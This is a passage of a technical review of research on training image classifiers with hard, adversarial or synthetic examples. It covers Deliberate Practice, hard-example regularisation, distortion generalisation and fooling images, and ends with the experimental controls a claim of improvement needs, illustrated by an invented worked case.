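Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared this method with generating all the images in advance. They trained vision transformers for the same number of steps with each method and tested them on real photographs. The table lists the number of training images and the accuracy. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and ImageNet-1k has the full 1,000 classes.

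| Dataset | All images generated in advance | Deliberate Practice |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 400,000 / 61.92% | 416,000 / 66.92% |
| ImageNet-100 | 4,000,000 / 62.32% | 3,138,000 / 68.88% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,300,000 / 44.12% | 1,308,000 / 50.23% |
| ImageNet-1k | 13,000,000 / 45.63% | 13,080,000 / 51.20% |

Using ten times as many ordinary generated images raised accuracy by less than two percentage points on either ImageNet-100 or ImageNet-1k. The researchers state that 400,000 Deliberate Practice images matched 3 million ordinary ones on ImageNet-100. Their detailed results are more favorable, because just 128,000 Deliberate Practice images gave 62.68% accuracy, slightly more than 4 million ordinary images did. On ImageNet-1k, 640,000 gave 47.91%, over 2 points more than 13 million ordinary ones. Guidance makes an image take 1.82 times as long to generate, but only half of the 640,000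 images used it, so the whole set took about one-fourteenth as long to generate as the 13 million ordinary images.

Adding images in stages doesn't explain the gain. With ω = 0, accuracy was almost the same whether the researchers added images in stages or generated them all in advance.

Training on hard synthetic images still worked far less well than training on real ones. In a longer run with 9.1 million images, the best ImageNet-1k classifier trained only on synthetic images reached 55.1% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for one trained on 1.3 million real photographs.

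### Too much guidance

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues varied the guidance strength on ImageNet-100, keeping the final number of images the same. They tested each classifier on the 5,000 validation photographs and on about 127,000 other real photographs that it had not been trained on.

| Guidance strength ω | Validation photographs | Other real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.58% | 63.09% |
| 0.03 | 66.70% | 68.00% |
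| 0.05 | 68.04% | 69.25% |
| 0.07 | 66.88% | 68.66% |

Accuracy rose by more than 6 points, then fell by 1.16 points on the validation photographs and 0.59 on the larger set. The rise is much stronger evidence than the fall. The researchers don't report repeated runs, so chance differences in training could account for some of the fall.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on 130,000 ordinary generated images, then added another 130,000 in a single round. To choose the new images, they generated a pool of up to 2.4 million and kept those with the highest entropy. As the pool grew, accuracy again rose and then fell. With guided generation, accuracy followed a similar curve but reached a higher level, using about one-fifth of the computation.

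These experiments don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of diversity. The researchers note that guided images are more diverse, and diversity seems to matter for this task. Without guidance, an older diffusion model gave 59.24% accuracy and a newer one 52.8%, a difference the researchers attribute to the newer model's less diverse images. Some of the gain from guidance may therefore come from greater diversity.

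### Selecting examples near the boundary

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also analyzed a linear classifier mathematically. Its inputs are lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and a linear rule gives each one its correct label. A separate linear model with weights wₛ decides which examples to keep for training:

keep x if |wₛ · x| ≤ ξ

The selecting model's score, wₛ · x, is zero at its decision boundary, so a smaller ξ keeps only examples closer to that boundary.

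Training examples near the decision boundary are useful because they narrow the range in which it could lie. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and the correct label changes at 0. Examples at −3 and 3 leave a gap of 6 that could contain the boundary, while examples at −0.2 and 0.3 leave a gap of 0.5.

The analysis predicts that moderate selection reduces the number of examples needed for a given accuracy, but that very strict selection lowers accuracy. A model with two inputs shows how strict selection can do this. Suppose both inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the selecting model uses only the first. With ξ = 0.1, it keeps 8% of the examples, and the first input's standard deviation among them is about 0.06. Because the first input varies so little, the estimate of how much weight it should get is about 17 times as uncertain as it would be with the same number of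 unselected examples.

The model used to select examples goes out of date during training, as a stored batch of failures does. If the classifier's boundary moves from 0 to 0.5, examples near 0 are no longer the closest to the boundary. Deliberate Practice therefore measures difficulty on the current classifier.

The generated images changed in a way that fits this argument. Early pictures of school buses often had unusual colors, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. The researchers also found that, for images the classifier got wrong when the program added them, its error rate had been lower earlier in training. This is weaker evidence, because only images with a 100% error rate were selected, so the rate could not have been higher at any other time. The paper doesn't compare guidance from the current classifier with guidance from a frozen one, which would be a better test.

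### Stopping an attack early

Adversarial training normally uses the most damaging pixel changes the attack can find within the perturbation budget. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack early, around when the network first makes a mistake.

For the three-pixel classifier used to illustrate PGD, with a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.06, the score falls from 1.0 to −0.44 after three steps. The classifier now picks the wrong label for the first time, with a loss of 0.94. Two more steps reach the edge of the budget, where the score is −1.3 and the loss is 1.54. Stopping at the third step still produces a misclassified input to train on, but with a lower loss.

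Early stopping also adjusts the attack to each image. An image near the decision boundary changes only a little, while one that the network keeps classifying correctly gets the full attack. This fits the RAAT experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which making smaller changes to images near the boundary raised accuracy on original images.

### Real photographs that are hard to learn

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied natural hard images instead of synthetic ones. They ranked the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 by how often a network misclassified the unaltered images during training, then removed either the easiest or the hardest 10,000 and trained adversarially on the rest.

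| Photographs removed | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest photographs raised accuracy under attack by 1.56 points but lowered original accuracy by 2.49 points. Whether these photographs are good training data therefore depends on which accuracy matters more. The benefit under attack grew until the researchers had removed about 20% of the photographs, and then shrank. With a perturbation budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, removing the hardest 10% lowered accuracy under attack from 83.04% to 82.70%.

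Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fit these photographs only by memorizing them. A network trained without the 5,000 hardest photographs classified none of them correctly under attack. Including them in training raised accuracy on them to as much as 100%, but the gain did not carry over to new images.

Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest photographs gave 77.60% accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. The hard photographs could hardly have done so well if most of their labels were wrong or if they looked little like the test images. Adversarial training on the same hard photographs, however, gave only 8.68% accuracy under attack, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, while the easy ones gave 39.56%.

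One of the paper's theorems helps explain this, using a linear classifier and an attack that moves every image toward the boundary by the same amount. Suppose a hard image has a score of 1 and an easy one a score of 4. Each image's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label, which is 0.27 for the hard image and 0.02 for the easy one. If the attack lowers both scores by 1, these values rise to 0.50 and 0.05. The hard image's effect grows by much more, so adversarial training widens the gap between the effects of hard and easy images.

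The other theorems make the stronger assumptions that hard images have no features that survive an attack on new images, and that each has a feature that normal images lack, which is reliable during training but fragile afterwards. Under these assumptions, adding hard images always lowers accuracy under attack. That conclusion follows mostly from the assumptions, though they have some support, since the network failed completely on the 5,000 hardest photographs when it hadn't trained on them.

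Lee and colleagues also found a way to keep the hard photographs while reducing the harm. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct label toward 1. Their method lowers this target for difficult images:

target probability = 1 − (1 − λ) · s

Here s is the image's difficulty, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the target for the hardest image. If λ is 0.7, an image of medium difficulty has a target of 0.85, and the other labels share the remaining 0.15.

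On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 51.80% to 54.03% and left original accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Lowering every image's target by the same average amount gave only 51.99% under attack, so most of the gain came from matching the target to the difficulty. The choice of difficulty measure mattered less. Using the loss gave 52.73%, and counting misclassifications during training gave the best result.

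### Class-contrastive influence

An image's difficulty doesn't directly show how much it will help training. In *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification*, Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2026) tried to measure usefulness itself. They started with 16 or 32 labeled medical images per class and used a diffusion model to generate more.

Their measure compares gradients. A training step on one image lowers the loss on another if the two images' gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. For a small set of generated images with the same label, the researchers computed the similarity to each labeled validation image, from −1 to 1. The score is

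(μ₀ − μ₁)² ÷ √(σ₀² + σ₁²)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average similarities to validation images of the two classes, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances. Suppose both variances are 0.02. Averages of 0.3 and −0.3 give a score of 1.8, while averages of 0.1 and −0.1 give only 0.2. The researchers used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the diffusion model to produce high-scoring images more often.

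The score is related to difficulty. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Kim and colleagues prove that the input with the largest gap between μ₀ and μ₁ is a weighted average of all the validation images from both classes. Such an input usually lies close to the decision boundary. They offer this proof as intuition, not as a guarantee for deep networks. One risk is that a picture halfway between a benign and a malignant tumor may not have a clear label. The paper does not report that doctors checked the generated images.

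The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for a vision transformer on breast scans.

| Training images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original images only | 0.828 |
| With images from a generator trained on misclassified scans | 0.778 |
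| With a random rectangle blanked out in some images | 0.873 |
| With images from the generator trained on the influence score | 0.885 |

Training the generator on misclassified scans made the classifier worse, which suggests that misclassification alone is a poor guide to useful images. But the generator had only 15 such scans, so it may have copied their peculiarities, and more scans might have given a different result.

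The influence score has a small advantage over simpler methods. Average AUC over three datasets was 0.873 with original images only, 0.885 with random blanking and 0.894 with the score. When noise, blur or compression was added to chest X-ray test images, the method did worse than training on the original images alone, with an average AUC of 0.893 compared with 0.907.

The method also uses labeled validation images to compute the score. On the X-rays, it initially used 135 of these per class, compared with 16 training images per class. Reducing the validation images to 16 per class hardly changed the result, but a fairer comparison would let the other methods train on the validation images too.

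Before using the score as a reward, Kim and colleagues tested whether it predicted usefulness across 100 training sets. Its correlation with validation loss was −0.24, so it explained only about 6% of the variation in that loss. The method's gains on the breast scans are better evidence for the score than this correlation.

### What could cause the reversal

The experiments give some support for a middle range of difficulty, but not for any single best level. Of the studies that generated new images, only Deliberate Practice made them harder until accuracy fell. In the medical experiments, AUC rose from 0.83 after 10 rounds of reinforcement learning to 0.89 after 20, the longest training compared. The results for pixel changes and natural photographs suggest that the best level depends on the network, the budget and the kind of accuracy that matters.

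Wrong labels could explain the reversal in Deliberate Practice, because strong guidance may produce pictures that no longer show the requested class. The paper doesn't report how many pictures people would accept as showing that class at each guidance strength.

Outliers are another possibility, and the one Askari-Hemmat and colleagues consider likely. A picture may still show a school bus but be so strange that no real photograph resembles it. Learning to classify it could use up training without improving test accuracy.

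The network may also have too little capacity to fit the hardest images along with the ordinary ones. AdvProp's results on small and large networks fit this explanation. The guidance experiment used only one size of network, so it can't show whether a larger one would benefit from stronger guidance.

The linear analysis predicts a reversal even though all its labels are correct, its inputs contain no strange outliers, and its classifier can represent the correct rule. Accuracy falls there because strict selection leaves training examples that vary too little in one direction. If people removed the invalid pictures at every guidance strength and accuracy still peaked at 0.05, wrong labels couldn't be the whole explanation. If the peak moved to stronger guidance in a larger network, limited capacity would be a likely cause.

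## Whether the gain reaches inputs of other kinds

Even hard inputs of a well-chosen difficulty may improve a classifier only on images much like them. A developer who retrains a traffic-sign classifier on foggy signs may want higher accuracy on any of four kinds of image:

1. new images under the same transformation, such as other signs in fog
2. images under other transformations, such as signs in snow
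3. fresh failures, which the generator finds when it runs on the retrained model
4. photographs that nobody has altered, including ones that differ from the training data because they come from another country, camera or season (a natural shift)

A gain on one of these is weak evidence of a gain on the others.

### New images under the same distortion

Networks can become very accurate on a distortion that is in their training data. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday classes, such as dogs, cars and chairs. Each network trained on one type of distortion, such as blur, low contrast or random noise. When tested on the same distortion, the networks were much more accurate than people. Their accuracy was above 70% on each of two types of noise, compared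 with 6.25% for guessing.

The comparison favored the networks because people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The test was also very similar to the training, since both drew distortion strengths from the same list. A classifier that is highly accurate in five densities of fog may still fail in thicker fog.

### Distortions left out of training

Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look similar to people, but when Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on either type, its accuracy on the other was close to chance.

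Adding more distortions to the training data hardly helped. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight image types each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks became accurate on every image type in their training data, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise that had been left out.

Networks that trained on uniform noise and one other distortion were more accurate on a few unfamiliar distortions than networks that trained on a single one. Geirhos and colleagues attribute much of this gain to longer training, because the networks that trained on two distortions did so for 200 epochs instead of 100, and a network that trained on uniform noise alone for 200 epochs also improved.

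These networks trained on distortions of random strength, not on inputs found to cause errors. A search for such inputs would probably choose stronger distortions, but only of the types its generator can make, so retraining on them could leave the same gap. This is consistent with the finding that FGSM training did not repair the errors that DeepHunter found.

### Similarity between training and test distortions

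Training on one transformation sometimes helps with another. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that this depends on how similar the two are. For example, training on shifted and rotated photographs improved accuracy on motion blur, while training on color changes did not. Their program sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of a photograph, producing an image that looks blurred.

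To measure similarity, they used the features in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which are the numbers it computes just before the label probabilities. For each transformation t, they calculated the average change in these features:

f(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

They then drew a large sample A of alterations from the training scheme and found the one closest to the test corruption:

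distance = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − c̄‖

where c̄ is the average of f over many examples of the corruption.

Suppose the features are two numbers and c̄ is (3, 0). A narrow training scheme always produces the change (1, 0), which is 2 away from c̄. A broad scheme produces (3, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, 5). The average of these three changes is 3.6 away from c̄, but the closest is only 1 away. Mintun and colleagues' measure uses the closest change, so by that measure the broad scheme is more similar to the corruption, even though two of its three changes are far from c̄.

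They chose the closest alteration because networks can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, they trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

Mintun and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions they examined, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption usually gave fewer errors on it. The measure worked poorly for brightness changes.

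As a safeguard, researchers often remove the exact test corruptions from the training data, but a similar transformation that remains can have much the same effect. Mintun and colleagues therefore made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They matched the new set to ImageNet-C in average difficulty for a network with standard training. The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 networks.

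| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (blends of common transformations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, where each removes almost 9 percentage points of error. On the dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian's gain shrinks to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3. DeepAugment, which alters images by changing a network's internal representation of them, gave the lowest error in combination with AugMix. But its gain was also uneven, at 31 points on one kind of noise and about 2 on scattered dark sparkles. (That network was a ready-made one with different training settings, so its comparison with standard training is less exact.)

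Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation. The models' error rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points on the new corruptions, so those corruptions were not simply harder.

Images that look similar to people may not have similar features in a network. Geirhos and colleagues used two types of noise that look alike, but training on one gave almost no protection against the other. A developer who chooses a held-out transformation by eye could therefore misjudge how hard the test is.

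*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant direction in research on corruptions and states that it consistently improves robustness. The results above suggest that this consistency depends partly on which corruptions researchers test. The same paper reports that features robust to noise and fog become scarcer in a network's deeper layers. The gaps that Geirhos, Mintun and their colleagues measured may have changed in size since, because many newer classifiers are trained on much larger and more varied image sets.

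### Fresh failures after fifteen networks

A generator may keep finding failures however often a developer retrains. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, studied images that people can't recognize but that a network confidently assigns to a class. They called these fooling images. Since such an image has no correct label among the original classes, they added an extra class for them:

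1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Start with random patterns, change them repeatedly, and keep the pattern on which the network is most confident for each class.
3. Add these patterns to the training data with the label "fooling image".
4. Train a new network on the enlarged data and search again.

The program described each pattern with a small formula that computed a pixel's brightness from its position. Such formulas tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

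On handwritten digits, the first network's median confidence in the fooling images made against it was 99.99%. This fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but rose to 99.15% for the fifteenth, when about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. Error on the original digits was 0.94% for the first network and 0.95% for the fifteenth, so by then retraining had barely changed either confidence in fooling images or accuracy on digits.

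On ImageNet, one retraining cut the network's median confidence on fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. It used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class. Retraining with fewer didn't prevent fooling. Error on the original photographs stayed at 42.6%. The new network's error on the enlarged test set was 41.0%, which Nguyen and colleagues think was lower because the extra class of fooling images was easier than the others.

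The researchers suspect that ImageNet gave a different result because the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. In another test that supports this explanation, they gave the retrained network 70 pictures of recognizable objects that people had made with the same kind of formula. The network put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, apparently because it had learned to detect the generator's style. This would also help it reject new patterns from the same generator.

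Retraining helped against this generator, but it may not protect the network from others. Nguyen and colleagues also fooled the original network by following its gradient, which produced images that looked quite different. Running this gradient search on the retrained network would have been a stronger test. They also retrained the ImageNet network only once, and in the digit experiments a fall in confidence after one round did not last.

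These results measure confidence in meaningless patterns rather than accuracy on valid inputs, so they don't predict how a classifier retrained on foggy signs will do. The search times that Dreossi and colleagues recorded are more encouraging for valid inputs, since each round of retraining made new failures slower to find.

### Real photographs after training on generated ones

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, ran one of the better-controlled tests on unaltered photographs. Their network did segmentation, which means that it labeled every pixel of a street scene instead of giving the whole image one label. They measured how well it found cars:

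IoU = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of car pixels the network labeled correctly, FP the number of other pixels it labeled as car, and FN the number of car pixels it missed. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network labels 90 of them as car, along with 10 pixels of road, the IoU is 90 ÷ 110, or 0.82.

Their tool, DESIGNATE, moves a virtual car through a simulated city and uses a GAN to turn each view into a realistic picture. It uses a genetic search to find scenes that have a low IoU and differ from one another. The researchers added up to 900 pictures to 2,975 real street photographs, retrained the network for 100 epochs, and tested it on other real photographs. They repeated the process ten times.

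| Retraining | Median IoU | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Original photographs only | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| With random generated scenes | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| With scenes chosen for low IoU | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| With scenes chosen for low IoU and diversity | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Further training alone provided 0.02 of the 0.08 gain in the median, random scenes added 0.01, and the search added the remaining 0.05. This is good evidence that hard synthetic inputs can improve results on real photographs more than random ones do, especially since the full search produced fewer pictures, about 720 on average.

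The search that optimized only for low IoU found harder scenes than the search that also optimized for diversity (median IoU of 0.67 versus 0.77), but its scenes were less useful for retraining.

In a second experiment, with photographs of the surface of Mars, the full search raised the median score from 0.44 to 0.53. The median doesn't show that the upper quartile, the score that a quarter of the photographs exceed, fell from 0.77 to 0.69. Retraining on the original photographs alone lowered the upper quartile further, to 0.63, so the added scenes probably didn't cause the fall.

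The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so neither experiment measured a natural shift. AdvProp's gain of 7 points on the difficult real photographs in ImageNet-A suggests that some gains do carry over to natural shifts. Mintun and colleagues note that two studies from 2020, one by Hendrycks and colleagues and one by Taori and colleagues, reached conflicting conclusions on whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it does when the synthetic and real corruptions are similar, which would explain the conflict if the studies differed in how similar theirs were. They didn't test this on real corruptions.

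### Controls for a claim of improvement

Each of these experiments suggests another explanation that a developer should rule out before crediting a gain to hard inputs.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Retrain another copy on the same number of randomly transformed images | Any altered images would have helped as much |
| Train every copy for the same number of weight updates | The gain came from longer training |
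| Divide the source photographs between retraining and testing before altering them | The network had trained on near copies of the test images |
| Test on a family of transformations unlike any in the retraining data | The gain applies to only one kind of change |
| Regenerate the hard set against each copy | Retraining repaired the old failures but left others just as easy to find |
| Report original accuracy | The gain came at the expense of ordinary images |
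| Repeat the training with several random seeds | The difference is due to chance |

A random seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Changing only the seed shows how much accuracy varies by chance.

Few studies include every control. In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) tried to test on images that they hadn't used for retraining, but some overlap remained. Their tool picks a small set of images for people to label, favoring those on which the network is unsure. It measures uncertainty with the score 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to label i. With two labels, this score is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

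The tool also looks for a diverse set of images. It describes each image by a list of features and calculates the squared volume that the lists span. This is 1 for two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.01 for two similar images with (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). A genetic search then looks for sets that do well on both measures.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 300 images selected from the original test set to the training data and retrained the network. They then tested it on the original test set and on versions of every test image altered by shearing, rotation, zooming, blurring or a change in brightness. The table shows the gains, which appear to be in percentage points. It also shows the 300 images as a share of the test set. Accuracy could rise by at most that share if the network improved only on those images or their altered copies.

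| Network and images | Share used for retraining | Gain, original test set | Gain, transformed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 3.0% | 9.26 | 15.82 |
| LeNet-1, digits | 3.0% | 11.10 | 14.76 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 3.0% | 4.17 | 7.69 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.53 | 6.85 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 2.50 | 6.18 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 1.2% | 1.24 | 1.26 |

The overlap can't explain most of the gain on transformed digits, because at least 12.8 of LeNet-5's 15.82 points came from images whose originals were not in the retraining data. But it could account for almost all of the gain on house numbers and all of ResNet-20's gain on the original test set. Testing only on the other 9,700 CIFAR-10 images and their altered versions would have resolved this.

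A larger concern is that much of the gain may have come from further training. The researchers deliberately undertrained some of their networks to leave room for improvement. LeNet-5 started with only 87.85% accuracy on digits, a task on which Yang and colleagues' networks scored almost 99%. Adding all 10,000 test images to the training data raised its original accuracy by 9.52 points, hardly more than the 9.26 from adding 300. The retraining comparison doesn't include a copy of the network retrained on randomly selected images, which would help test this.

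The comparison between selection methods is more reliable because each supplied the same number of images. On the transformed digits, LeNet-5 gained 15.82 points with DeepGD's selection and about 13 with each of three other methods.

### An invented gain of 76 points

In this invented case, a team's classifier identifies trees from photographs of their leaves. The team uses PGD to make five altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs. It randomly assigns 4,000 of the 5,000 altered images to retraining and keeps the other 1,000 as a stored hard set. The old model scores 12% on the stored set. A model trained from scratch on the original data and the 4,000 hard images scores 88%, so the team reports a gain of 76 percentage points.

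The first problem is that the random split leaves almost every test image with a near copy in the retraining data. A test image lacks one only if the other four versions of its photograph are also in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The team starts again, first dividing the photographs into 800 for retraining and 200 for testing. It also trains two comparison models for the same number of weight updates, one with 4,000 extra ordinary photographs and the other with 4,000 images that have random pixel changes within the same perturbation budget. It trains each of the three new models with five seeds and averages the results, which vary by about 2 points either way.

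| Test set | Old model | Extra ordinary photographs | Random pixel changes | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored hard set | 12% | 61% | 66% | 67% |
| Regenerated hard set | 12% | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Blurred photographs | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Original test set | 91% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

Dividing the photographs first lowers the score on the stored set from 88% to 67%, so near copies accounted for 21 points of the 76-point gain. Retraining on extra ordinary photographs accounts for another 49 points, mostly because the stored set is biased against the old model. Random pixel changes add 5 points. That leaves 1 point for the search for hard images, which is less than the variation between seeds.

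The retrained model is no more accurate than the old one on blurred or original photographs, and a new PGD search lowers its accuracy to 13%, almost as low as the old model's. The team could still try making new hard images throughout training.
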